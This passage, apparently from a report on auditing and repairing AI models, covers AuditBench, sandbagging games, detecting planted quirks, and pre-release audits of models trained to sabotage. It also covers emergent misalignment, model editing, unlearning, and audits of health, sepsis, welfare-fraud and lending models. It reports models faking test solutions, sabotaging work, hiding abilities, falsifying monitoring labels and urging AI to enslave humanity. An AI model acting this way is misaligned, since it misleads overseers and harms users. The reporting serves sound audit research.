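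Another target gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. An investigator has little reason to claim to work at Anthropic, so chatting with the target rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

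In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, a useful tool, the investigator never used it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and misread it. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. The data scientists made much the same mistake when they saw a strange jump at age 38 and decided that it made sense. The judge could recognise a relevant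 clue because it had the answer, but the investigator had to come up with the answer first.

A better investigator might narrow this gap, because Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

### Is black-box access enough after all?

AuditBench's best tools all use black-box access, which only partly conflicts with the conclusion of Casper and colleagues that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The best tool still failed in 42% of runs, so an auditor couldn't use it to rule out a fault. The investigator also had to say only what the target does, while much of the case for deeper access concerns why a model does it. And the best tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, because the auditor must be able to submit raw text, write the start of the target's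 answer or have the target write as the user.

AuditBench is evidence against the idea that deeper access to a model reliably improves an audit. The same autoencoder that exposed the bias against regulation gave little help on average with any type of target. AuditBench did not test access to training data, the kind of access that mattered most to the four human teams.

Expert auditors with deep access can fail too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a team looked for models that hid their abilities. The team classified one of five models correctly, then two of five once it could train them. How much any form of access helps therefore depends on how the model acquired its fault, how well it hides the fault and what the auditors do with the evidence.

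### Are planted faults like natural ones?

A planted fault may be easier to find than an ordinary one, because auditors in an auditing game usually know that something is wrong, and training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its activations. A planted fault may also be harder to find, because the researchers have trained the model to conceal it. Models have had no such training for most ordinary faults, such as an aversion to one postcode.

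Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easily it is found, in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The success of internal tools still varied widely. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards.

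They then trained further models to imitate the original ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a real model rarely has. These models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a tool's score on models that all acquired their faults in the same way is weak evidence of how well it will do on other models.

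In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models without planting flaws in them. Their software ran models on real users' prompts, flagged unexpected answers, and edited the prompts to see what had caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names and in one of 30 after the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

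The researchers next showed a strong AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some copies of this predictor could also use activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a third tool that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions on average. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools improved some predictions but made others worse by about as much.

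Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why such tools do better in auditing games. A planted quirk can show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as submarines. In the Gemma example, the cause was one of many ordinary details in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know which one had produced the error. The cause appeared explicitly in the third tool's output in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

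The experiment was narrower than a real audit. The predictor could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the test it was meant to predict. The experiment therefore did not test interventions such as swapping Texas for California in the Dallas example. It does suggest that editing the prompt and running the model again, when an auditor can do so, is a better first step than reading activations. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2.

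### Audits with no answer key

AuditBench counted its investigator as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. In a real audit, nobody can tell the auditor which guesses are right, so the auditor has to test all ten and may find that several are true of the model, or none. All 56 AuditBench targets also had a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often its investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

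A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret as well. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a fault like those in AuditBench, and uses a method that finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 0.21/(0.21 + 0.5), or about 30%. With a method that finds faults 22% of the time, the average for the hardest targets, the chance is about 44%. For a real model, the auditor doesn't know which of these rates applies.

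Companies can at least test their audit procedures on models with known faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

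The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This is encouraging for catching crude misbehaviour, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

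Audits of production models find real problems. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in June and July 2025, and Anthropic says OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies of leading models from several developers, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. Nobody knows how many problems the auditors missed, so these findings can't be used to calculate a success rate.

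Editing prompts can provide some of the known answers needed to check results, but it can't show whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test and didn't mention it. Anthropic used internal tools to study questions like this one in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic usually hedges in these cards about how far to trust the results, because there is no known answer to check them against.

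## Can an auditor change a model without breaking something else?

Repairing a fault that an auditor finds can cause new faults. For the loan model, the side effects are easy to calculate. Suppose the bank accepts that the model treats missed payments too harshly and halves their weight, from −0.9 to −0.45. Our declined applicant's probability of repayment rises from 0.27 to 0.475, still just short of approval. Every other applicant's score rises by 0.45 for each payment they missed, and nobody's falls. At a debt ratio of 0.4, someone with one missed payment now needs an income of 32,500 rather than 55,000, and someone with two needs 55,000 rather than 100,000. The bank can run both formulas on last year's applications and list every decision that would have been different, but it can't calculate whether the people it newly approves will repay.

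### Overrides, inputs and labels

An override or a new cut-off requires only authority over how the bank uses the model's output, not access to its internals. Both are easy to reverse. But two loan officers may treat identical applicants differently when overriding the model, and a lower cut-off also helps people the fault never affected.

To correct an input, someone needs control of the data that reach the model. For example, the bank could count only missed payments from the past two years. But the weight of −0.9 came from loans for which the bank had counted both old and new missed payments. If recent missed payments are a stronger warning than old ones, the corrected model will be too lenient on people whose missed payments are all recent.

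Removing an input altogether usually means retraining, which shifts part of that input's effect onto the other weights. Suppose missed payments tend to rise by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in the debt ratio. If the bank drops missed payments and retrains, the weight on the debt ratio moves from −3 to roughly −4.8, and the constant from 1 to about 1.09. Our declined applicant now scores about 0.17 and gets the loan. But someone with the same income, a debt ratio of 0.6 and no missed payments falls from 0.2 to about −0.79 and no longer gets one.

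Correcting the label requires the training data, the training software and someone who can find out what really happened to each loan. In the earlier example, where branch managers recorded too few failures, correct labels would stop the retrained model giving income too much weight. But if half the loans came from the north and half from the south, the recorded failure rate would also rise from 6% to the true 10%. The model would forecast lower repayment overall, and the bank would refuse more people unless it also moved the cut-off.

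### Redrawing one curve

Additive models allow more precise repairs. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) points out that people can edit each curve independently, because the model adds the curves' contributions. The editor needs a copy of the curves, plus cases with known outcomes to check how the edit affects accuracy.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes software for making such edits. In the paper's example, a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors expect that risk to rise gradually between ages 81 and 87, so they redraw that part of the model's age curve to match. One panel shows how the edit affects the model's performance, another describes the patients it affects, and a third records each change and the reason for it, so the doctors can undo it later.

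A curve that looks sensible can still be wrong. In the validation example, an additive model that fitted the data would subtract 1.58 for the first missed payment. An auditor who thinks one missed payment is usually a forgotten bill might reduce the subtraction to 0.5. The model would then forecast that 845 in 1,000 borrowers with one missed payment will repay, far more than the 650 who did.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) warns that a model may no longer perform well after someone edits one of its curves by hand. It proposes choosing another model from the Rashomon set instead, which contains the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. When a user asks for a particular curve, the software checks whether any model in the set has it. In the paper's example, the curve for blood pressure jumps at about 60. No model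 in the set had the curve the user requested, and the closest one available kept a small jump. The user then knows that removing the jump completely would reduce accuracy by more than the margin allows.

### Why a network is harder to change

A weight in a neural network affects every input that activates its neuron, whereas the loan formula's weight on missed payments affects only people who have missed payments. If a developer weakened the Llama neuron that adds "John" to stop the model naming the program John the Ripper, the model might also get worse at naming John the Evangelist. Behaviour also usually depends on many neurons, so the developer would have to change many weights that also affect other behaviour.

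With fine-tuning, an auditor doesn't have to choose the weights by hand, but does need examples of the desired behaviour and access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. The model may also learn things from the examples that nobody intended.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote such code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能*. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

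An auditor would normally repair a model by training it on good examples, but examples that look harmless aren't always safe. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that emergent misalignment did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational material. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments that produced it with data such as aesthetic preferences, where no single example was objectionable. The paper also cites evidence that further training on benign data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer therefore can't establish that a fine-tuning set is safe by reading each example.

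The size of the effect is still in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions, so a short list of questions could easily miss it.

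Steering changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It requires access to activations on the computers that serve customers, and the company can switch it off at once. Because patterns overlap, steering one concept can also alter another. In the earlier two-neuron example, a text about rabbits produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). Removing the Texas direction leaves (0, 0.8), which is the pattern for capital cities. The false confessions in AuditBench were another side effect of steering.

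### ROME: rewriting one fact in the weights

Most methods for directly editing a language model's weights are designed to change single facts. The best-known, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), needs white-box access. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Researchers first used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts. For example, the model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers ran this prompt normally and saved the activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. On a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. If the right answer became more likely again, that activation carried information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the activations that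 mattered most were in the MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME treats one of these layers as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and the layer multiplies it by a table of weights W to get the value v, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. One table can hold many such pairs. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

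1. It finds the key k* by running the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and averaging the activations at the last token.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
3. It replaces W with a new table, Ŵ, that turns k* into v*.

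The new table is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives. The added part is "rank one", meaning it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Of all the tables that turn k* into v*, the edited one changes the values for the old keys least, measured by squared error.

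Even when an edit keeps other subjects' values as close as possible to the originals, some may still change a lot. Suppose keys have only two numbers, C treats all directions alike, and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its value, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change intended for the Space Needle, because its key points partly in the same direction.

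Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They checked paraphrases of each statement, and neighbouring subjects for which the old answer was still right.

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in paraphrases | Prefers the old answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
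| After ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME almost always changed the target fact and did little harm to neighbouring facts. But it edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's landmark. Human readers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a version fine-tuned with limits on how far the weights could move.

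### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's success is weak evidence that understanding leads to control, even though its designers located the fact and then edited that spot. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits, but ROME still changed them. At its usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts that causal tracing placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero.

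The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. An editor would do better to use the layer that works best on average than to use tracing to locate each fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information that the model adds in others. Many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Causal tracing may therefore correctly locate the information without showing which layer to edit. The experiments covered short factual statements in two fairly small models, so other behaviours may differ. But a successful edit doesn't prove that an auditor's diagnosis was right, since editing a layer that had little to do with the fault might have worked equally well.

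### What happens to edits in realistic use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tried six editing methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly. Published tests had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average was 38.5% when the edited model had to answer in the ordinary way.

Much of the difference came from two shortcuts in the older tests. In one, the tester fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake couldn't spoil the rest. In the other, the tester cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid any mistakes after it. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name again and again. Another correctly wrote that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

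Edits can also tie an answer to a name regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods tested failed badly on such negated prompts, on all four datasets.

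Companies would need to make many edits over time, and the damage can accumulate. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If they normally vary by about 0.01 in one direction, an edit that shifts them by 0.02 is tiny but still twice the usual variation, so later layers receive something quite unlike what they received in training. Ren and colleagues call this a hypothesis, though larger distortions were associated with worse results for several methods.

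In tests on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, storing corrected facts as text and adding the relevant ones to the prompt worked much better than any weight edit. After a long series of corrections, the model gave the new answer 90% of the time with this method, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit, the best method that changed the weights. Several other weight-editing methods, including ROME, scored between 0% and 2%. Edited reasoning models sometimes began with the new fact but returned to the old one as they reasoned. Adding text makes each answer slower, but the company can read, correct or delete what it added.

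Edits made with the newest methods last longer. Many older methods calculate each edit without accounting for earlier ones, so the total change to the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, in theory, produces the same weights after each edit as making all the edits at once. On Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the new facts held after 10,000 edits, and scores on general language tests hardly fell. But only 49.0% held in paraphrases, and the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8%, compared with 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits.

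The edit may not be responsible for all of a low score like that. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model scored only 15.5% on a similar measure before anyone edited it, and AlphaEdit roughly halved that. Auditors therefore need scores from both before and after an edit. Still, an edit that works for one wording but fails for half the paraphrases is a poor repair for a deployed model.

### Does unlearned material come back?

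Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge or an ability, such as how to make a weapon, rather than replace one answer with another. The developer needs white-box access, examples of what the model should forget, and examples of what it should keep. The developer then trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely while trying to preserve the rest. A model that no longer gives those answers may still hold the information, and a little further training can reveal it.

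*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, with one trained on data that had been filtered to remove the unwanted material. When both were then trained on that material, the RMU model regained the knowledge within 50 steps, while the filtered one took 350. A model trained with the paper's own method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to particular weights, also took 350 steps, but developers have to apply that method during the original training.

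A model can relearn forgotten material without anyone attacking it. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained some biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data, and that relearning worked better when the new data overlapped more with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that similarity of form may matter more than topic. Forgotten answers came back after training on questions in the same format about different people, but not after training on material about the same people in another format. A company could therefore accidentally undo an auditor's repair in a routine update.

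Some unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a fresh network to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning, and the new network relearned the removed material much more slowly. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) found that the rule for updating the weights affects how easily the material returns. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model gave only 3% of the forgotten answers after later fine-tuning. When the researchers retrained it on two of the five forgotten topics, it answered 5% of questions on the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Unlearned material doesn't always come back quickly, but an auditor can't tell whether it will from the model's answers alone. The auditor has to test this by fine-tuning a copy, or ask the developer to.

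### Testing a change

Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applications, and the model marks down people from one postcode. The bank fine-tunes it to stop. An auditor could test the new version like this, mostly with black-box access:

| What to test | Example | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target cases | Applications from that postcode that the old version marked down | The repair doesn't work |
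| Near neighbours | The next postcode; the same address worded differently | The repair is too narrow or too broad |
| Unrelated tasks | Summarising letters, doing sums, refusing dangerous requests | The repair has spread to other behaviour |
| Affected groups | Approvals and errors by age, sex and region | Other people now bear the cost |
| Holdout cases | Applications that the person making the repair has never seen | The repair fits only the known examples |

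The model should answer as it would for customers, with its usual instructions and no help with length or wording. Some test cases should check that the model doesn't overdo the new behaviour, as the negated questions did for edited facts. For example, the bank's model should still notice when an applicant has given two different addresses.

Domingues and colleagues' benchmark is a good template for the unrelated tasks. It asks a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, leaving out any about the subject of the training. It scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. It also measures ability and refusals, since a model that has become confused may look malicious. For most of the training sets, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers. A change probably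 comes from the extra training itself if it appears in both copies, and from the answers if it appears in only one.

A change can improve a model's average accuracy while harming a small group, and the average alone won't show the harm. Suppose a hospital retrains a model, and its errors across 10,000 patients fall from 1,000 to 950. Among the 500 patients over 85, however, errors rise from 50 to 90, or from 10% to 18%.

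A holdout set also becomes less reliable each time it is reused. If a useless repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tries 20 such repairs on the same cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The auditor should therefore use new cases after a failure.

Even a good set of tests won't cover everything, so the company should keep the old weights and settings and decide beforehand what would make it return to them. It could run both versions on live applications for a month while acting on only one, and have someone review the cases where their decisions differ. After that, it should repeat the tests whenever it updates the model, particularly if the repair involved unlearning. Going back to the old version doesn't help people who have already been wrongly refused.

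### Changes approved in advance

If regulators require fresh approval for every change, companies may put off repairs, but if they require it for none, the model in use may soon differ greatly from the one they approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for AI-based medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer includes a plan in its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

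FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance replaced a December 2024 version, according to National Law Review.

For example, a plan for software that reads chest X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software every six months on images from new hospitals. The plan might require the new version to find at least as many cases of pneumonia as the old one, overall and in each age group, on images that the developers had never seen. If the new version failed this test, the old one would stay in use.

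Such a plan makes the manufacturer commit to a test before it knows the result, but it works only for changes that someone foresaw. If an auditor finds that the software relies on a text tag in the corner of the image, the plan may contain no suitable repair, and the manufacturer may have to apply again. Auditors could still use such plans to make their findings last, by getting a test for the tag added to the conditions every later version must meet.

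### Can the auditor who designs a repair still judge it?

The auditor who found a fault often understands it best and may know best how to repair it. But the 2011 bank guidance called for reviewers who had not built the model, and an auditor who designs a repair has built part of it. If the repair failed, that auditor would have to report their own mistake. If the company also pays the auditor for the repair, the auditor has a financial reason to find that it worked.

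The bias can be unintentional. An auditor who wants to help our declined applicant will notice that a weight of −0.45 on missed payments gives a probability of 0.475, while −0.4 gives exactly 0.5, and would naturally recommend −0.4. The applicant then passes the test, but only because the auditor chose the weight for that purpose, so the result doesn't show whether −0.4 is right for anyone else.

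Keeping auditors out of repairs would waste what they know, and a company working alone might choose the easiest change that makes the complaint go away. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to describe the fault and set the pass mark before the repair begins, and for the developer to choose the method. If the auditor does propose the method, someone else should choose the holdout cases and run the final test. For a small scoring model, a colleague could do this with a spreadsheet in a few days. For a language model, the second reviewer needs much the same access as the first, and developers have so far been reluctant to give even one reviewer that access.

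## What happened when outsiders examined systems in use?

Few published examinations of systems in use report what access the outsiders had, what they could explain, whether the system changed and who checked the change. Five that report at least some of these details cover a health-risk score, a hospital alarm, a welfare-fraud model, a lending model and the software that selects who sees an advertisement.

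### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help. One such product covers 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the best-known study of it. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, and health systems offered help to the patients with the highest predicted costs.

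*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores with patients' health. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem came from the label, which was the cost of care. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one can't easily get to a clinic and so costs $6,000 a year instead of $10,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give that person the lower score. As with the bank's label for failed loans, ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

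To work this out, the researchers needed the scores, the medical records and the knowledge that the software predicted costs, but not the model's weights.

The researchers then worked with the vendor, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to combine health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used past data and did not establish whether hospitals went on to use the new version.

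### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of American hospitals use. Its sepsis model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays from 2018 and 2019 at their own hospital, and published the results in 2021. They had the scores and the patients' records, but they hadn't built the model and had no say over it.

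Epic's information sheet gave its sepsis prediction model an accuracy of 76–83%, but the researchers measured 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. These figures are areas under the curve (AUCs), meaning the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

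Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that Epic criticised the findings.

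A later Michigan study came closer to explaining the scores. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the researchers think some of the model's inputs may reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. If so, its alarms mostly repeat what doctors already think.

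The researchers could only suspect this because they didn't know how much weight each input had. As with COMPAS, the obstacle was secrecy rather than complexity. This version of the model was a logistic regression, like the loan formula, so an auditor with the weights could have seen how much an order for antibiotics added to the score.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the formula with a set of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own patients, and it adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage following a suspected infection. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company explained the new definition by saying that Sepsis-3 hadn't existed when it developed the first model and that doctors had helped it choose the definition. The study may have prompted the change, but the timing doesn't prove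 that it did.

Outsiders have since checked the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and ran both versions on the same patients.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of the four | 65–84% | 82–92% |
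| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic had reported 83–86% for the second version, which this time was close to the outsiders' figures. The new version was better at every site but still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. The score threshold that catches 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses more alerts than they can handle.

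The results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out early scores for patients who hadn't yet had a blood count, which at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases. Alerts from the new version may also have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3. Because Epic changed the definition, the type of model and the training data together, nobody can tell from this comparison which change helped most.

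By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the improved second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What Rotterdam's model revealed that its documents hadn't

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk and investigated those near the top of the list. Some had their homes searched. Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years asking dozens of governments across Europe for models like this one, and only Rotterdam handed over the model file.

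The city first gave the journalists the source code, a list of the inputs ranked by importance, performance reports and a handbook for its data scientists. It refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising each input instead. The journalists found real records, without names, in the code behind the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, stresses how much the investigation depended on this accidental disclosure.

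The documents alone were damaging, since the city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Age was by far the most important input, but a ranking by importance doesn't show whether youth raises or lowers a score. The code includes instructions for training the model, but not the 500 decision trees that training produced. An auditor with only these documents could have listed suspicious inputs, such as ability in Dutch, but would not have known how the model used them.

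With the model file, the journalists could run experiments. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Everything else about each person stayed the same, so any difference in scores came from that one input. They tested the other inputs the same way.

In the ordinary data, women scored on average 0.01 higher than men, but when only sex was changed, the gap was almost 0.02. Other differences between men and women had offset part of the penalty for being female. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number of high scores by only 9%. Most of the difference between parents and other people therefore came from characteristics that go with being a parent, rather than from parenthood itself.

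Changing every input about Dutch language skills from strong to poor made a person about 2.2 times as likely to get a high score. The journalists also changed inputs in combination, though the model's 315 inputs allowed too many combinations to test them all. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man.

The leaked records also showed that the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model penalised people heavily for being young, based on very few examples.

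*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that examining the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare could have revealed its bias before the city used it. That bias would have been a good reason not to build the model. But examining the categories alone couldn't have shown that the penalty for women was twice as large as it looked, or that the penalty for parents was mostly indirect.

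The journalists couldn't find out whether people with high scores committed more fraud, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. They therefore couldn't compare error rates between men and women. Some of their invented people were unlikely, such as pensioners with small children. They repeated the tests on a synthetic dataset and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists had the file, because its own tests found bias it couldn't remove. Government-backed auditors had also criticised the model, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund. Van Schie and colleagues credit the journalists with ending its use in 2023, but the city and Lighthouse both give the date as 2021. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it was designing a replacement that would be easy to explain. It declined to share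 the details, so the journalists couldn't test whether the new model was better.

### A fairer lending model that nobody adopted

Upstart runs an online platform whose model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from where they studied. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, warned that this could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. The three agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax and its statistical experts examine the model as an independent monitor.

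The monitor had Upstart's data and could train new versions of the model. It first compared approval rates between groups and investigated any ratio below 0.90. For example, if a lender approves 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.85. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. That didn't prove that Upstart had broken the law, but under American law a lender may have to replace a model if a less discriminatory one would serve its business as well.

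Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search for alternative versions of the model. The monitor used software to try many subsets of Upstart's existing inputs and to vary the training settings. It retrained the model each time and measured both its error and the gaps between groups, and two versions stood out.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
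| Increase in error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
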